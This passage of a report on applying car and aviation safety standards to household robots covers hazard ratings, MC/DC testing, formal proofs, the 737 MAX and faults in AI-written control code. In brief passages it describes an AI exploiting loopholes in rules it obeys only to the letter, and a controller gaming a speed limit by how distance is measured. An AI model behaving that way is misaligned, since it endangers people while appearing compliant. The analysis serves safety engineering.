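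ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for machine learning. It covers unsafe behaviour that results from inadequate outputs, design errors or hardware faults in an AI component, and it works alongside the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the non-AI parts around them.

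In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a camera that detects stop signs. The vehicle's engineers first decide how many signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, then derive a requirement that the machine learning model detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. They also list the conditions under which the model must perform, including four levels of rain, four of fog and signs that are up to half hidden. The list gives 1,728 possible combinations, and the training data should cover every one that can occur. People who did not develop the model assemble the images for the final check and add difficult cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog.

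For a household robot to recognise a child, as a car recognises a stop sign, its maker would need images of children of different ages and in different postures, under different fabrics, in good and bad light. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) treats gaps in a data set as a possible cause of accidents and proposes analysing them like any other hazard. For the robot, a lack of images of children under blankets would be such a gap.

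The 95% figure would need particular care because a blanket hides the child in every frame, so the model may miss ten frames in a row for the same reason. If errors in successive frames were independent, a model that misses 5% of frames would do that only about once in ten trillion tries. The maker should therefore measure how often the robot misses a child altogether, as well as how often it misses a frame.

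If a model can't meet its requirement everywhere, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the developers to tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle where it falls short. A household robot's developers might report that its detector misses a child fully covered by a blanket. The engineers could then forbid the robot to step on blankets, which would make the child safer without improving the detector.

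A bigger weakness is that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI, a criticism made in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Suppose a robot maker tolerates one dangerous miss per million hours. If the robot encounters a covered child once every 1,000 hours, it can miss one in 1,000. If it encounters one every ten hours, because the family has a toddler who often hides, it can miss only one in 100,000. Nobody has measured which encounter rate is more realistic. ISO has marked both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, but a revised car standard is unlikely to supply that rate.

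### Roads and living rooms

Roads have lanes, signs and speed limits, and most drivers have passed a test, so ISO 26262 defines controllability by what an average trained driver can do. Schildbach notes that this assumption is already weaker for automated cars, whose passengers may be unable to drive, so their controllability rating generally rises to C3. In a home, the person in danger may be a baby with no training. Household robots also have hardly any accident history, whereas road engineers can draw on decades of crash statistics.

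A depot can keep people out of some areas, and the depot study rates hazards there separately from hazards in areas where people can walk freely. A family could do something similar with a stair gate, but a robot meant to bring tea to the sofa has to work around people.

Robots have a great advantage over cars because they can move slowly. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres per hour has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 5,000 times as much as a 30-kilogram robot at walking pace. A robot can also stop in a hallway without being hit from behind. These differences make many collision hazards less severe than on a road and should lower their ASIL. They don't lower the rating for spilling boiling water, which can scald someone however slowly the robot moves.

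Even the definition of a "slow" speed may not transfer to household robots. The depot study classes speeds below ten miles per hour, or 4.5 metres per second, as having a low collision impact. Yet in Paez-Granados and Billard's tests with a child dummy, a collision at 3.1 metres per second carried a 32% chance of serious chest injury. A robot maker that copied the depot's categories could rate a dangerous speed as low impact.

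The car standards' method of rating severity, exposure and controllability therefore makes sense in a kitchen too, but the ratings themselves have to be based on evidence from kitchens.

### NVIDIA's claim for Halos

In 2026 the chip company NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics and claimed that it can extend its car safety work to robots instead of rebuilding it. The company cites more than 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety and over seven million lines of safety-assessed code. It argues that cars and robots can share development processes, tools and basic standards, and says that the German testing companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have confirmed compliance in both fields. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in these claims because it sells the product.

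The claim is plausible for the lower layers. The robot computer has a physically separate section for safety functions, with its own power and clocks, and one version of the software keeps critical programs apart from the AI. These features provide freedom from interference, which a robot needs as much as a car does. The car industry also has an established way to reuse such parts, in which a supplier can develop a component without knowing the final product if it documents the component's failure rates and the assumptions behind them. The robot maker must check that those assumptions hold in a home.

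NVIDIA's main worked example is a warehouse. Fixed cameras watch a loading area, and when nobody is there, the system temporarily mutes the safety functions of a forklift inside a trailer so it can work faster. If a worker enters or the images deteriorate, the forklift's safety functions come back on. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. This setup would be harder to use in a living room, which has no marked loading area and where few families would want cameras covering the whole room.

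Opinions elsewhere in the industry are mixed. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Michal Siwinski of the chip-design company Arteris calls the car industry probably the best model for robots, because cars and robots both move and must be dependable. Rajesh Velegalati of Keysight, which sells testing tools, counters that robots differ in how they can move and how they fail, and that the rules for them are less developed. Adam White of Infineon, a partner in Halos, says his company is still working out which parts of a humanoid need functional safety at all. All three work for companies that supply the industry, but Velegalati's objection bears most directly on homes, because a household robot, unlike a car, can fall over when its computer stops and may be carrying boiling water.

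NVIDIA also runs an inspection lab, accredited by an American standards body. The lab checks whether customers have integrated Halos correctly before an outside agency certifies the product. The company says this lets customers concentrate on their own application. For a household robot, that application includes recognising the toddler, holding the pan and deciding what to do about the blanket.

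## What would aircraft software standards require?

A robot maker that followed aviation practice would write down exactly what its safety-critical software must do, link every line of code to one of those requirements, and have someone other than the programmer check the most critical parts. The main document, DO-178C, covers only software aboard aircraft. Its methods would suit a small program that stops a motor under a few stated conditions, but would help little with a neural network that must recognise a child.

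### How software gets its level

Aircraft engineers decide how critical a piece of software is before anyone writes it. They follow two documents from the engineering society SAE International, ARP4754B (on developing an aircraft and its systems) and ARP4761A (on assessing their safety). The engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as braking on the runway, and ask what would happen if each one failed or acted at the wrong moment. They classify each of these failure conditions by its worst effect. Then they work out which faults in which systems could cause each one, and give each piece of software a Design Assurance Level from A to E.

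Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that this assessment, not the software itself, determines the level. The same code could be level A in one aircraft and level D in another.

Each level has a list of objectives, which are results the developer has to demonstrate, for example that the requirements don't contradict each other. The counts below come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools.

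| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision, with proof that each condition matters by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
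| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

A robot maker couldn't copy these categories unchanged. Aviation guidance classifies a failure that kills a small number of passengers as "hazardous" and reserves "catastrophic" for failures that typically destroy the aircraft. On that scale, software whose failure could fatally scald a toddler would be assigned level B, although the car method gave the same accident its strictest level. For a home, it makes more sense to treat any failure that could kill someone as catastrophic.

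As in the car standard, redundancy can lower the required level. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent items both fail, the developer may build both to level B instead of A.

### One failure in a billion hours

A failure condition is catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the numerical limit comes from the requirement that no such condition be expected during the working life of all the aircraft of one type. A modern type makes up to a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the condition may occur at most about once per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

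That limit applies to a condition of the whole system, such as losing all the brakes, from every cause combined. DO-178C, like the car standard, sets no failure rate for software. Tables like Rapita's list 10⁻⁹ in the same row as level A, so the limit is easy to mistake for a measured software failure rate.

Suppose an aircraft has two brake computers, and the hardware of each fails at random once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁹. But if both computers run the same faulty program, they can fail together, and multiplying their hardware failure rates no longer gives the chance of losing both. Engineers can't measure that chance directly, since confirming 10⁻⁹ by testing alone would take over 100,000 years. They rely instead on rigorous development to make such a fault very unlikely.

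Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that methods like those of levels C and D can support claims of roughly one failure in a million and one in a thousand, respectively, but they call such figures speculative. A robot maker that met all 71 objectives of level A would have good reason to trust its code, but no basis for advertising one failure in a billion hours.

### Requirements, links and reviewers

Regulators don't require developers to use DO-178C. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accepts it as one way to comply, provided the developer satisfies every objective for the assigned level. Developers have more freedom in how they satisfy the objectives, because the activities described in the document are only suggestions.

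*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructed the argument behind those objectives for the American regulator, the FAA. At level D, the argument has two main steps. The developer shows that the software's requirements faithfully reflect what the aircraft system needs, and then that the finished program meets those requirements on the actual computer, including when it receives abnormal inputs. Level C adds the detailed design and source code that come between the requirements and the finished program, which largely explains the increase from 26 objectives to 62.

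Levels B and A add only nine more objectives, but far more objectives require independence, which means that the person who verifies a piece of work can't be the one who produced it. Rapita counts 33 such objectives at level A and five at level D, though other published counts are slightly lower.

DO-178C also requires developers to trace requirements forward to code and code back to requirements, so that they find requirements nobody implemented and code nobody asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a developer who installs a whole mathematics library to get a few trigonometric functions and must then show that the unneeded parts can do no harm. A robot maker might copy an open-source arm driver that automatically restarts the arm ten seconds after a stop, which could injure a child whose hand is in the way. Tracing the code back should expose this feature, because no requirement would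 lead to it.

The tests must come from the requirements too. If testers read the code and write tests to confirm what it does, the tests will pass even when the code is wrong. Engineers run the requirements-based tests first, then measure which code those tests exercised. Any code the tests didn't exercise points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a feature that shouldn't be there.

Holloway and Graydon also found that neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why meeting these particular objectives is enough. When the committee tried to write a full rationale, its members mostly agreed that the objectives were necessary but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why. The safety record of airliners is good evidence that the full set of objectives works, but a robot maker can't use it to determine which ones it could drop to save money.

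### Four tests instead of eight

The strictest coverage measure, required at level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the car standard also highly recommends at ASIL D. It applies to decisions such as this one:

Stop if (a person is near AND the robot is moving) OR a sensor has a fault.

The decision has three conditions, each true or false, which makes 2³ = 8 combinations. Four tests are enough to show that each condition can change the result by itself:

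| Test | Person near | Robot moving | Sensor fault | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Stop |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Carry on |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Carry on |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Stop |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether a person is near, and the result changes, so that condition affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the robot's movement, and tests 3 and 4 for the sensor fault. If a programmer had typed OR instead of AND, the robot would stop in test 2. If the programmer had forgotten the sensor, the robot would not stop in test 4. The more conditions a decision has, the more tests MC/DC avoids. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination takes 1,024.

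Running only four of the eight tests can miss a mistake even in this small example. Suppose the programmer wrote the OR as an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one side is true. All four tests still pass, and the coverage is complete. But if a sensor fails while a person is near the moving robot, both sides are true and the robot keeps moving. Of the four combinations left out, only this one reveals the mistake. A careful tester might try it anyway, because any sensor fault is required to stop the robot. For a rule this short, a maker should run all eight tests.

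### Why coverage fails for a neural network

MC/DC is useful because each condition in the stop rule has a defined meaning. A person is either near or not, and an engineer can look up what the robot should do in each case. The calculations in a neural network have no documented meaning of this kind.

Many neural networks contain something like a decision, because a common type of artificial neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. If each neuron counts as a decision with a single condition, it needs only two tests, one on each side of zero, and a modest set of varied photographs might cover most of the neurons. But a network with 1,000 such neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, or about 10³⁰¹. Not all of these patterns can occur, but the test set would sample almost none of those that can. A tester also wouldn't know the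 right output for each neuron, because no requirement specifies it.

Full test coverage of the stop rule doesn't help either. If the detector mistakes the child under the blanket for laundry, the rule receives "no" for "person near" and correctly lets the robot continue.

### Proof instead of tests

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically. A proof can cover every possible input, so it can replace some reviews and tests, but the developer still has to show the same things. When Holloway and Graydon compared the arguments for one part of level D, the version with DO-333 had the same form as the ordinary one, with added reasons why proof counts as evidence. A company that relies on a proof tool may also have to qualify the tool under a companion document, DO-330.

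A speed limiter shows what a proof can add. Suppose a robot near people may move at no more than 0.5 metres per second, and the code sets the commanded speed to 0.5 if it is greater than 0.5. Two tests, at 0.3 and 2 metres per second, give complete coverage at every level, and both pass.

If an earlier calculation divides zero by zero, computers commonly store the result as a special value called "not a number", and any test of whether that value is greater than something is false. The limiter therefore passes it to the motor controller, whose response is unpredictable. A proof tool used to show that the output never exceeds 0.5 could not complete the proof for this case and would report it.

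The engineer fixes the fault, and the proof succeeds. However, a command of −5 metres per second also satisfies "no more than 0.5", so the robot may still reverse at ten times the intended speed. The proof is correct, but the requirement should have limited the speed in both directions. No analysis of the code against that requirement would reveal the omission.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An error of this kind in the software's requirements contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A function called MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, one sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

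MCAS pushed the nose down when the sensor reading was high, as designed, and investigators did not trace the crashes to a coding error. Boeing's safety assessment had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major" because the company assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the many other warnings that a false sensor reading would set off at the same time.

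More thorough testing of the MCAS code would have done little to help, because the tests would have confirmed the behaviour that brought the aircraft down. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process to supply sound requirements, and that software can meet its requirements perfectly and still fail to do what it was intended to do. Bloomfield and Rushby class MCAS as a system failure, in which parts that work as specified combine to cause an accident, sometimes after one component fault.

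The 737 MAX crashes are a poor argument for discarding the aviation rules. Those rules prohibit commercial aircraft designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophic failure, so MCAS could not have relied on one sensor if Boeing had classed its malfunction as catastrophic. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and normally acts only once per event.

Robot makers could easily repeat Boeing's mistake. A humanoid might use a single tilt sensor to detect when it is about to fall and lean the other way. A false reading would then make the robot throw itself over, perhaps onto a child beside it, even though the code worked as intended. A maker that rated this hazard lower because a parent would pull the child away in time would be repeating Boeing's assumption about pilots, but applying it to people with no training.

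### What aviation accepts from machine learning

Regulators have not yet settled how to approve learned software for the most critical jobs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators must assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software, and that developers must establish where a model stops being dependable. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, describes similar uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

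In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would at first accept machine learning only where the learned part contains nothing at level A or B. A developer may not use a backup to lower the level of items inside that part. EASA intends to revisit the limit as experience grows. Where developers can't fully explain or assure a model, EASA suggests monitoring its output and switching to a traditional backup when something looks wrong. The backup may have to be independent of the model, and it can't make up for a poor safety assessment.

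In a home, this limit would rule out relying on a learned network alone to keep a 30-kilogram robot from falling on a toddler. A monitor would help only if its backup controller could also keep the robot balanced.

The guidance has since widened but is not yet final. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) noted that engineers may not be able to fully describe learned behaviour by breaking requirements down step by step, as they do for ordinary systems. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that by September EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal with rules for particular fields of aviation.

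EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August. For the first time, it covers advanced automation, in which a system may operate with no person present, as a household robot would while its owner is at work. It also adds reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which robot developers often use for walking and balance.

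Industry is writing its own standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint committee formed in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE, the European standards body, still listed the standard as a draft in late October 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a new target of 31 December. A separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. The draft also covers formal methods, according to EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025). These methods can show that small changes to an image won't alter a network's answer, but they can't prove that a detector finds every toddler, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a toddler.

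### Cost and the speed of change

Whether aviation methods are affordable for a $20,000 robot depends largely on how often its software changes. As a hypothetical example, if verifying a small stop function to level A cost $2 million, that would be $200 per robot across 10,000 robots, or 1% of the price of a NEO. If the company changed the function every week and repeated all the work each time, the cost would be $10,400 per robot per year.

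Aviation changes more slowly than household robotics. The previous edition, DO-178B, dates from December 1992. The committee that updated it met from March 2005 to November 2011 and was instructed to stay compatible with the old edition wherever possible. That pace suits brakes, whose purpose hardly changes over an aircraft's life, but a household robot may learn to load a dishwasher in one update and to carry a child's bath toys in the next.

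Oversight after approval also makes airliners safer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system in which companies report incidents promptly, investigators examine them without looking for someone to blame, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX until late 2020. They cite a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Household robots have no comparable reporting system, so adopting DO-178C alone would give a robot maker only part of what makes flying safe.

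### When nobody can write the specification

Requirements are the hardest part of aircraft software standards to transfer to household robots. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses this problem for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person across most kinds of work. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, previously worked at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance and a sensor package for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each part had to do. For example, a sensor had to report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise, within a stated range of conditions.

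An AI that founds and runs a company has no such specification. Byrnes writes that "nobody knows" what it should be doing at any given moment, and that it would be valuable for this reason, because it could invent businesses no one has thought of. He argues that specifying only what the AI must not do wouldn't solve the problem. A clever AI that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, and if an AI reliably obeys their spirit, a 300-page list is no better than the single instruction not to do bad things. Byrnes still regards rigorous engineering as the least that AI developers need, but says nobody yet knows how to apply it.

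Commenters on the post disagreed. One recommended Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis methods, in which engineers specify the unwanted outcomes and the situations that make them possible. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, its designers have to prevent it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Another suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless in cold rain.

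A household robot can be specified more completely than a company but less completely than a sensor. Nobody can write a full specification for tidying a kitchen, but an engineer can require that the robot never move faster than 0.25 metres per second within a metre of a person. Leveson's approach fits this well, since "holding hot liquid above a person" can reasonably be treated as a hazardous state, like standing in a thunderstorm. The loophole problem remains in a milder form. If the speed rule measures distance from the robot's hand, a controller trained to finish quickly could keep the hand just over a metre away and swing a long-handled pan past someone's face at full speed. The list of hazards can also be incomplete, for example if nobody had thought of the lamp cord and the pitcher.

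Byrnes's point about the track applies mainly to the detector, because the speed rule is the same in every home, while lighting, blankets and the way children play vary.

### A stop function built to aviation rules

Despite these limits, aviation methods are still useful for a small function that reads the robot's speed, the distance to the nearest person and the health of the sensors, and then allows, limits or stops motion. One commenter on Byrnes's post, who had worked on large cloud systems, warned that beyond about 99.9% reliability each further improvement requires far more from developers, partly because they have to give up any feature too complicated to prove correct. That is a good reason to keep object recognition and chore planning out of this function.

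For a function of a few hundred lines, a maker could reasonably adopt most of the level A practices:

- Engineers write requirements for missing, late and impossible inputs as well as normal ones. If the detector sends nothing for a tenth of a second, for example, the function assumes that a person is near.
- They link each requirement to its hazard, code and tests in both directions, and remove code that no requirement explains.
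- They test every combination of conditions where there are few enough, use MC/DC where there are not, and run the tests on the robot's own computer.
- They prove the numerical limits, including limits on reverse motion.
- Someone who did not write the code reviews it, and a second person challenges the hazard assessment behind it.

The maker would also have to keep other programs from interfering with the function, and change the function only rarely. The maker could omit the paperwork meant for aviation authorities, and should not claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

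The benefit is greatest for an arm or a wheeled base, where the function can keep the speed down with simple motor limits and brakes. On a legged robot, the evidence for the function's few hundred lines of code does not show whether the balancing software can stop the robot without a fall.

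## What goes wrong when control code is written quickly?

Control code written quickly contains the same kinds of mistakes as any other code, but people have had less time to find them. The dangerous mistakes are often hard to notice because the program starts, passes its tests and moves the robot correctly nearly all the time.

### Three kinds of haste

Engineers were shipping hurried code long before AI could write code. A team preparing a demonstration might switch off a collision check because it keeps stopping the arm. If the demonstration goes well and the company brings the launch forward, the team may forget to switch the check back on.

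AI agents can now write robot code before release much faster than a team of people can. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees without robotics expertise formed two teams and tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In a follow-up with the same title, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the job to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. Opus took under ten minutes on the four tasks that both teams had finished, such as connecting to the dog's camera. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Opus still couldn't steer the dog precisely enough to bring the ball back, and none of the tasks involved low-level control such as balancing.

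A model can also write or choose code while the robot is running, in response to a request that nobody has tested. Engineers can in principle review code for weeks before release, but code that a model writes for the request "put the pot on the stove" may start moving the arm seconds later.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The best-documented example of how quickly code can now be written comes from outside robotics. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude, working at once, translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into Rust in May 2026. They converted 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. At Claude's pace, translating the 109,504 lines of C++ that Figure replaced with its balance network would take a little over two days.

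Nobody could have read the result in that time. The change added about a million lines, which would take a person about 5,000 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Other copies of Claude reviewed the code instead, and Bun's test suite, with about a million checks on each main platform, passed before Sumner accepted the change.

The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently in each. In one case, a single line did some work and checked the result. The new language removes such checks from the version that users receive, and this removed the work too. On a robot, a line like that might set the arm's speed limit and confirm that the motor drive had accepted it. The limit would then be set on robots running the developers' test version but not on the robots the company sold.

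Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 old bugs. But few robot makers have a million checks to run on their own code.

### Eight faults in a kitchen

A programmer, human or AI, can easily miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. The instruction "Put the mug on the table" omits the requirement that the handle stay out of a toddler's reach. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of AI agents that program robots, cites an analysis in which about a quarter of failed tasks involved a success condition that the instruction left out or contradicted.

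It is just as easy to make mistakes about units or coordinate frames, the sets of axes a program uses to measure positions and speeds. If a program sends "90", meaning degrees, to a joint that takes radians, it commands more than 14 full turns. In Project Fetch, the team using Claude produced a map with flipped coordinates.

A real-time control loop has to finish each cycle by a deadline. Suppose a stop function should run every 10 milliseconds, but writing to a log file occasionally delays it by 80 milliseconds. An arm moving at one metre per second travels another eight centimetres during that delay. Ordinary tests may miss the problem because they check that the output is correct but not necessarily that it arrives on time.

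Control code can act on sensor data that is valid but out of date. If the camera freezes and the program keeps using the last image, which shows an empty doorway, it will still treat the doorway as empty when a child walks through. The program needs to check the image's timestamp and slow the robot when the image is too old.

Unhandled faults can turn small problems into large ones. A loose sensor cable should make the robot stop safely, but it may crash the balancing program instead. *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026) collected 33 real defects in open-source robot navigation software, 17 of which involved poor input checking. In one, setting a certain value to zero made the program divide by zero.

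Defaults determine what happens when nobody has made a choice. A gripper that opens whenever its software restarts will drop the pan it is holding. If the speed limit is missing from a settings file, the program could treat it as zero or as no limit, and only zero is safe. A hurried programmer may also leave in a temporary value. The Bun rewrite had a temporary limit of 64 instead of the original 2,048, and real projects reached it.

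Some code works only in simulation, where a towel never catches on a drawer handle and a program can look up the exact position of every object. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 391 simulated robot tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of them with full access to the simulator and unlimited restarts, but 30% with only the robot's sensors and, in most tasks, a single attempt.

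Finally, a test can contain the same mistaken assumption as the code. If the same person or model writes both, a misunderstanding about the robot goes into both, and the test passes even though the code is wrong. Li and colleagues observe that when a model writes the checks, it is often the same model that wrote the program.

### A speed limit in the wrong frame

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm must not move its hand faster than 0.5 metres per second near a person. An engineer or an AI agent writes a function that calculates the hand's speed from the arm's joints and slows the arm if the result exceeds the limit.

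The unit tests cover every branch of the code, and all of them pass. They check commands of 0.3, 0.5 and 2 metres per second, 2 metres per second in reverse, and an invalid number. The function leaves 0.3 and 0.5 unchanged, reduces both 2 metres per second commands to 0.5, and turns the invalid number into a stop.

The mistake is that the joints only show how fast the hand moves relative to the robot's base. A child standing in the room is hit at the hand's speed relative to the floor, which is

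v_floor = v_base + ω × r + v_arm,

where v_base is the velocity of the base, ω its turning rate, r the position of the hand measured from the axis about which the base turns, and v_arm the velocity that the function calculates. The terms add as vectors, so direction matters.

| What the robot does | Speed the function calculates | Speed of the hand over the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still and reaches forward | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
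| Drives forward at 0.6 m/s with the arm still | 0 | 0.6 m/s |
| Drives forward at 0.6 m/s and reaches forward | 0.5 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| Turns on the spot at 1.5 radians per second, hand 0.7 m from the axis | 0 | 1.05 m/s |

At 1.1 metres per second, the hand has nearly five times the energy it would have at the limit. When the robot turns on the spot, the hand moves sideways at twice the limit, but the function calculates a speed of zero.

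More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they all supply a speed measured from the base and check it against 0.5. A rule checker would find nothing wrong, since both speeds are in metres per second. Engineers could even prove mathematically that the output never exceeds 0.5 without discovering the fault. A test on a real arm could also miss it if they parked the base for their own safety.

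*RoboDX* (Dan, 2026), a set of repair tasks for simulated robots, checks for frame mistakes by shifting and rotating the whole simulated world and confirming that the robot's path through it stays the same. The check would catch many such errors but not this one, because rotating the room doesn't change how fast the robot drives across it.

A better test moves the hand at the same speed in two ways. The robot first stands still and moves its hand forward at 0.6 metres per second, then holds its arm still and drives forward at the same speed. The hand's speed relative to the floor is the same in both cases, so the robot should slow down both times, but the faulty robot slows down only when the arm moves. This test still depends on the tester thinking of the moving base, and the requirement should have specified speed relative to the floor.

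### Three experiments with older models

*Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks* (Chen, Su and Cummings, 2025) tested how well six models from early 2025 could write three kinds of route-finding program. Each program had to find a route across a 20-by-20 grid without touching rectangular obstacles, on an easy, a medium and a hard map. A model got up to five attempts, and if none worked, the researchers examined its least flawed program.

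The models did best with Dijkstra's algorithm, a textbook way to find the shortest route. When the researchers asked for the shortest route, five of the six programs found it on all three maps, and the sixth crashed on the hard one. No model correctly implemented the Voronoi method, which keeps the route as far as possible from every obstacle. Five used a different route-finding method instead, and one produced nonsense. A maker who had chosen the Voronoi method to keep its robot well clear of a toddler would have got a program that took the robot to its destination without the extra clearance.

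The third method grows random branches from the starting point until one reaches the goal. Over 100 runs on the hard map, GPT-4o's program succeeded 16% of the time and Grok 3's succeeded every time. Three of the programs never checked for the edge of the grid, so their routes could leave it, which in a home could mean going off the top of the stairs.

The study did not use a robot or compare the code with code written by human programmers. Chen and colleagues conclude that such code is unfit for safety-critical use without rigorous testing, which is true of code from any source.

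*Impact of LLM-Assisted Coding in Creativity and Robustness of Robot Controllers*, by Baldini, Braccini and Roli, compared people programming with and without AI. In 2025, the researchers gave 13 students at the University of Bologna three hours to program a simulated wheeled robot to find and follow a black line. Seven used the May 2025 version of Microsoft's Copilot, and six worked without AI. The researchers ran each program 100 times on each of five tracks, two of which the students had not seen. They then repeated the runs with five times as much noise, as a rough substitute for moving from simulation to a real robot.

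The students without Copilot did better on average on every track. The Copilot group wrote the best programs for the three familiar tracks but had no such lead on the two new ones. With more noise, the Copilot group's scores dropped while the other group's stayed about the same. There were so few programs that one or two weak students could shift an average, and both groups had some whose robots barely worked. The result suggests a problem with code that suits only the conditions its author tried, but can't show how common the problem is.

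The Copilot group's programs were also more alike. A robot maker who asks an AI for two versions of a safety function, hoping to find mistakes by comparing them, may therefore get the same mistake in both.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a technical report from Middle East Technical University, Öztop (2026) tested whether six AI tools could follow MISRA C, a set of coding rules from the car industry. In December 2025, Öztop asked each tool three times for a checksum that detects corrupted messages and three times for a method of packing data for transmission. A robot's computer might use both to communicate with its motors, though neither is specific to robots.

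Although the prompt prohibited violations, the checksum programs broke 0.3 to 2.3 rules on average, depending on the tool, and the harder packing programs broke 1.0 to 15.4. Most of these violations were probably harmless. Leaving a function at more than one point, which breaks only an advisory rule, was by far the most common in the packing programs. But three violations involved calculating a memory address that might be invalid, which can corrupt other data.

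Claude's packing programs had the fewest rule violations, but only one of the three worked, because the other two added stray zeros to the data. All three of ChatGPT's programs worked, with an average of 5.3 violations. A maker who chose between the two tools using only a rule checker would have picked Claude, even though its code usually failed.

### What newer models do better

Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. In *ControlHarbor* (2026), agents designed controllers for simulated machines. All 18 controllers for standard problems, such as keeping a formation, passed. Walking was harder. Of the 71 controllers that used SIMBICON, an established method for two-legged walking, 43 passed. All 14 controllers that simulated many possible movements before choosing one failed because they exceeded the grader's budget, which suggests that such controllers may also miss deadlines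 on a real robot.

Models now seem to depend less on example code available online than Chen and colleagues had suggested. In six of nine *ControlHarbor* sessions with an unusual soft arm driven by air pressure, agents reached a level of precision that the benchmark's own reference controller had not.

Newer models are also good at repairing robot code, by one measure. Dan put known faults into the navigation code of a simulated wheeled robot and let AI agents read the code, edit it and run the simulator. A repair counted if the robot then drove correctly through 21 missions the agent had not seen and passed other hidden checks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 98 of 100 tasks.

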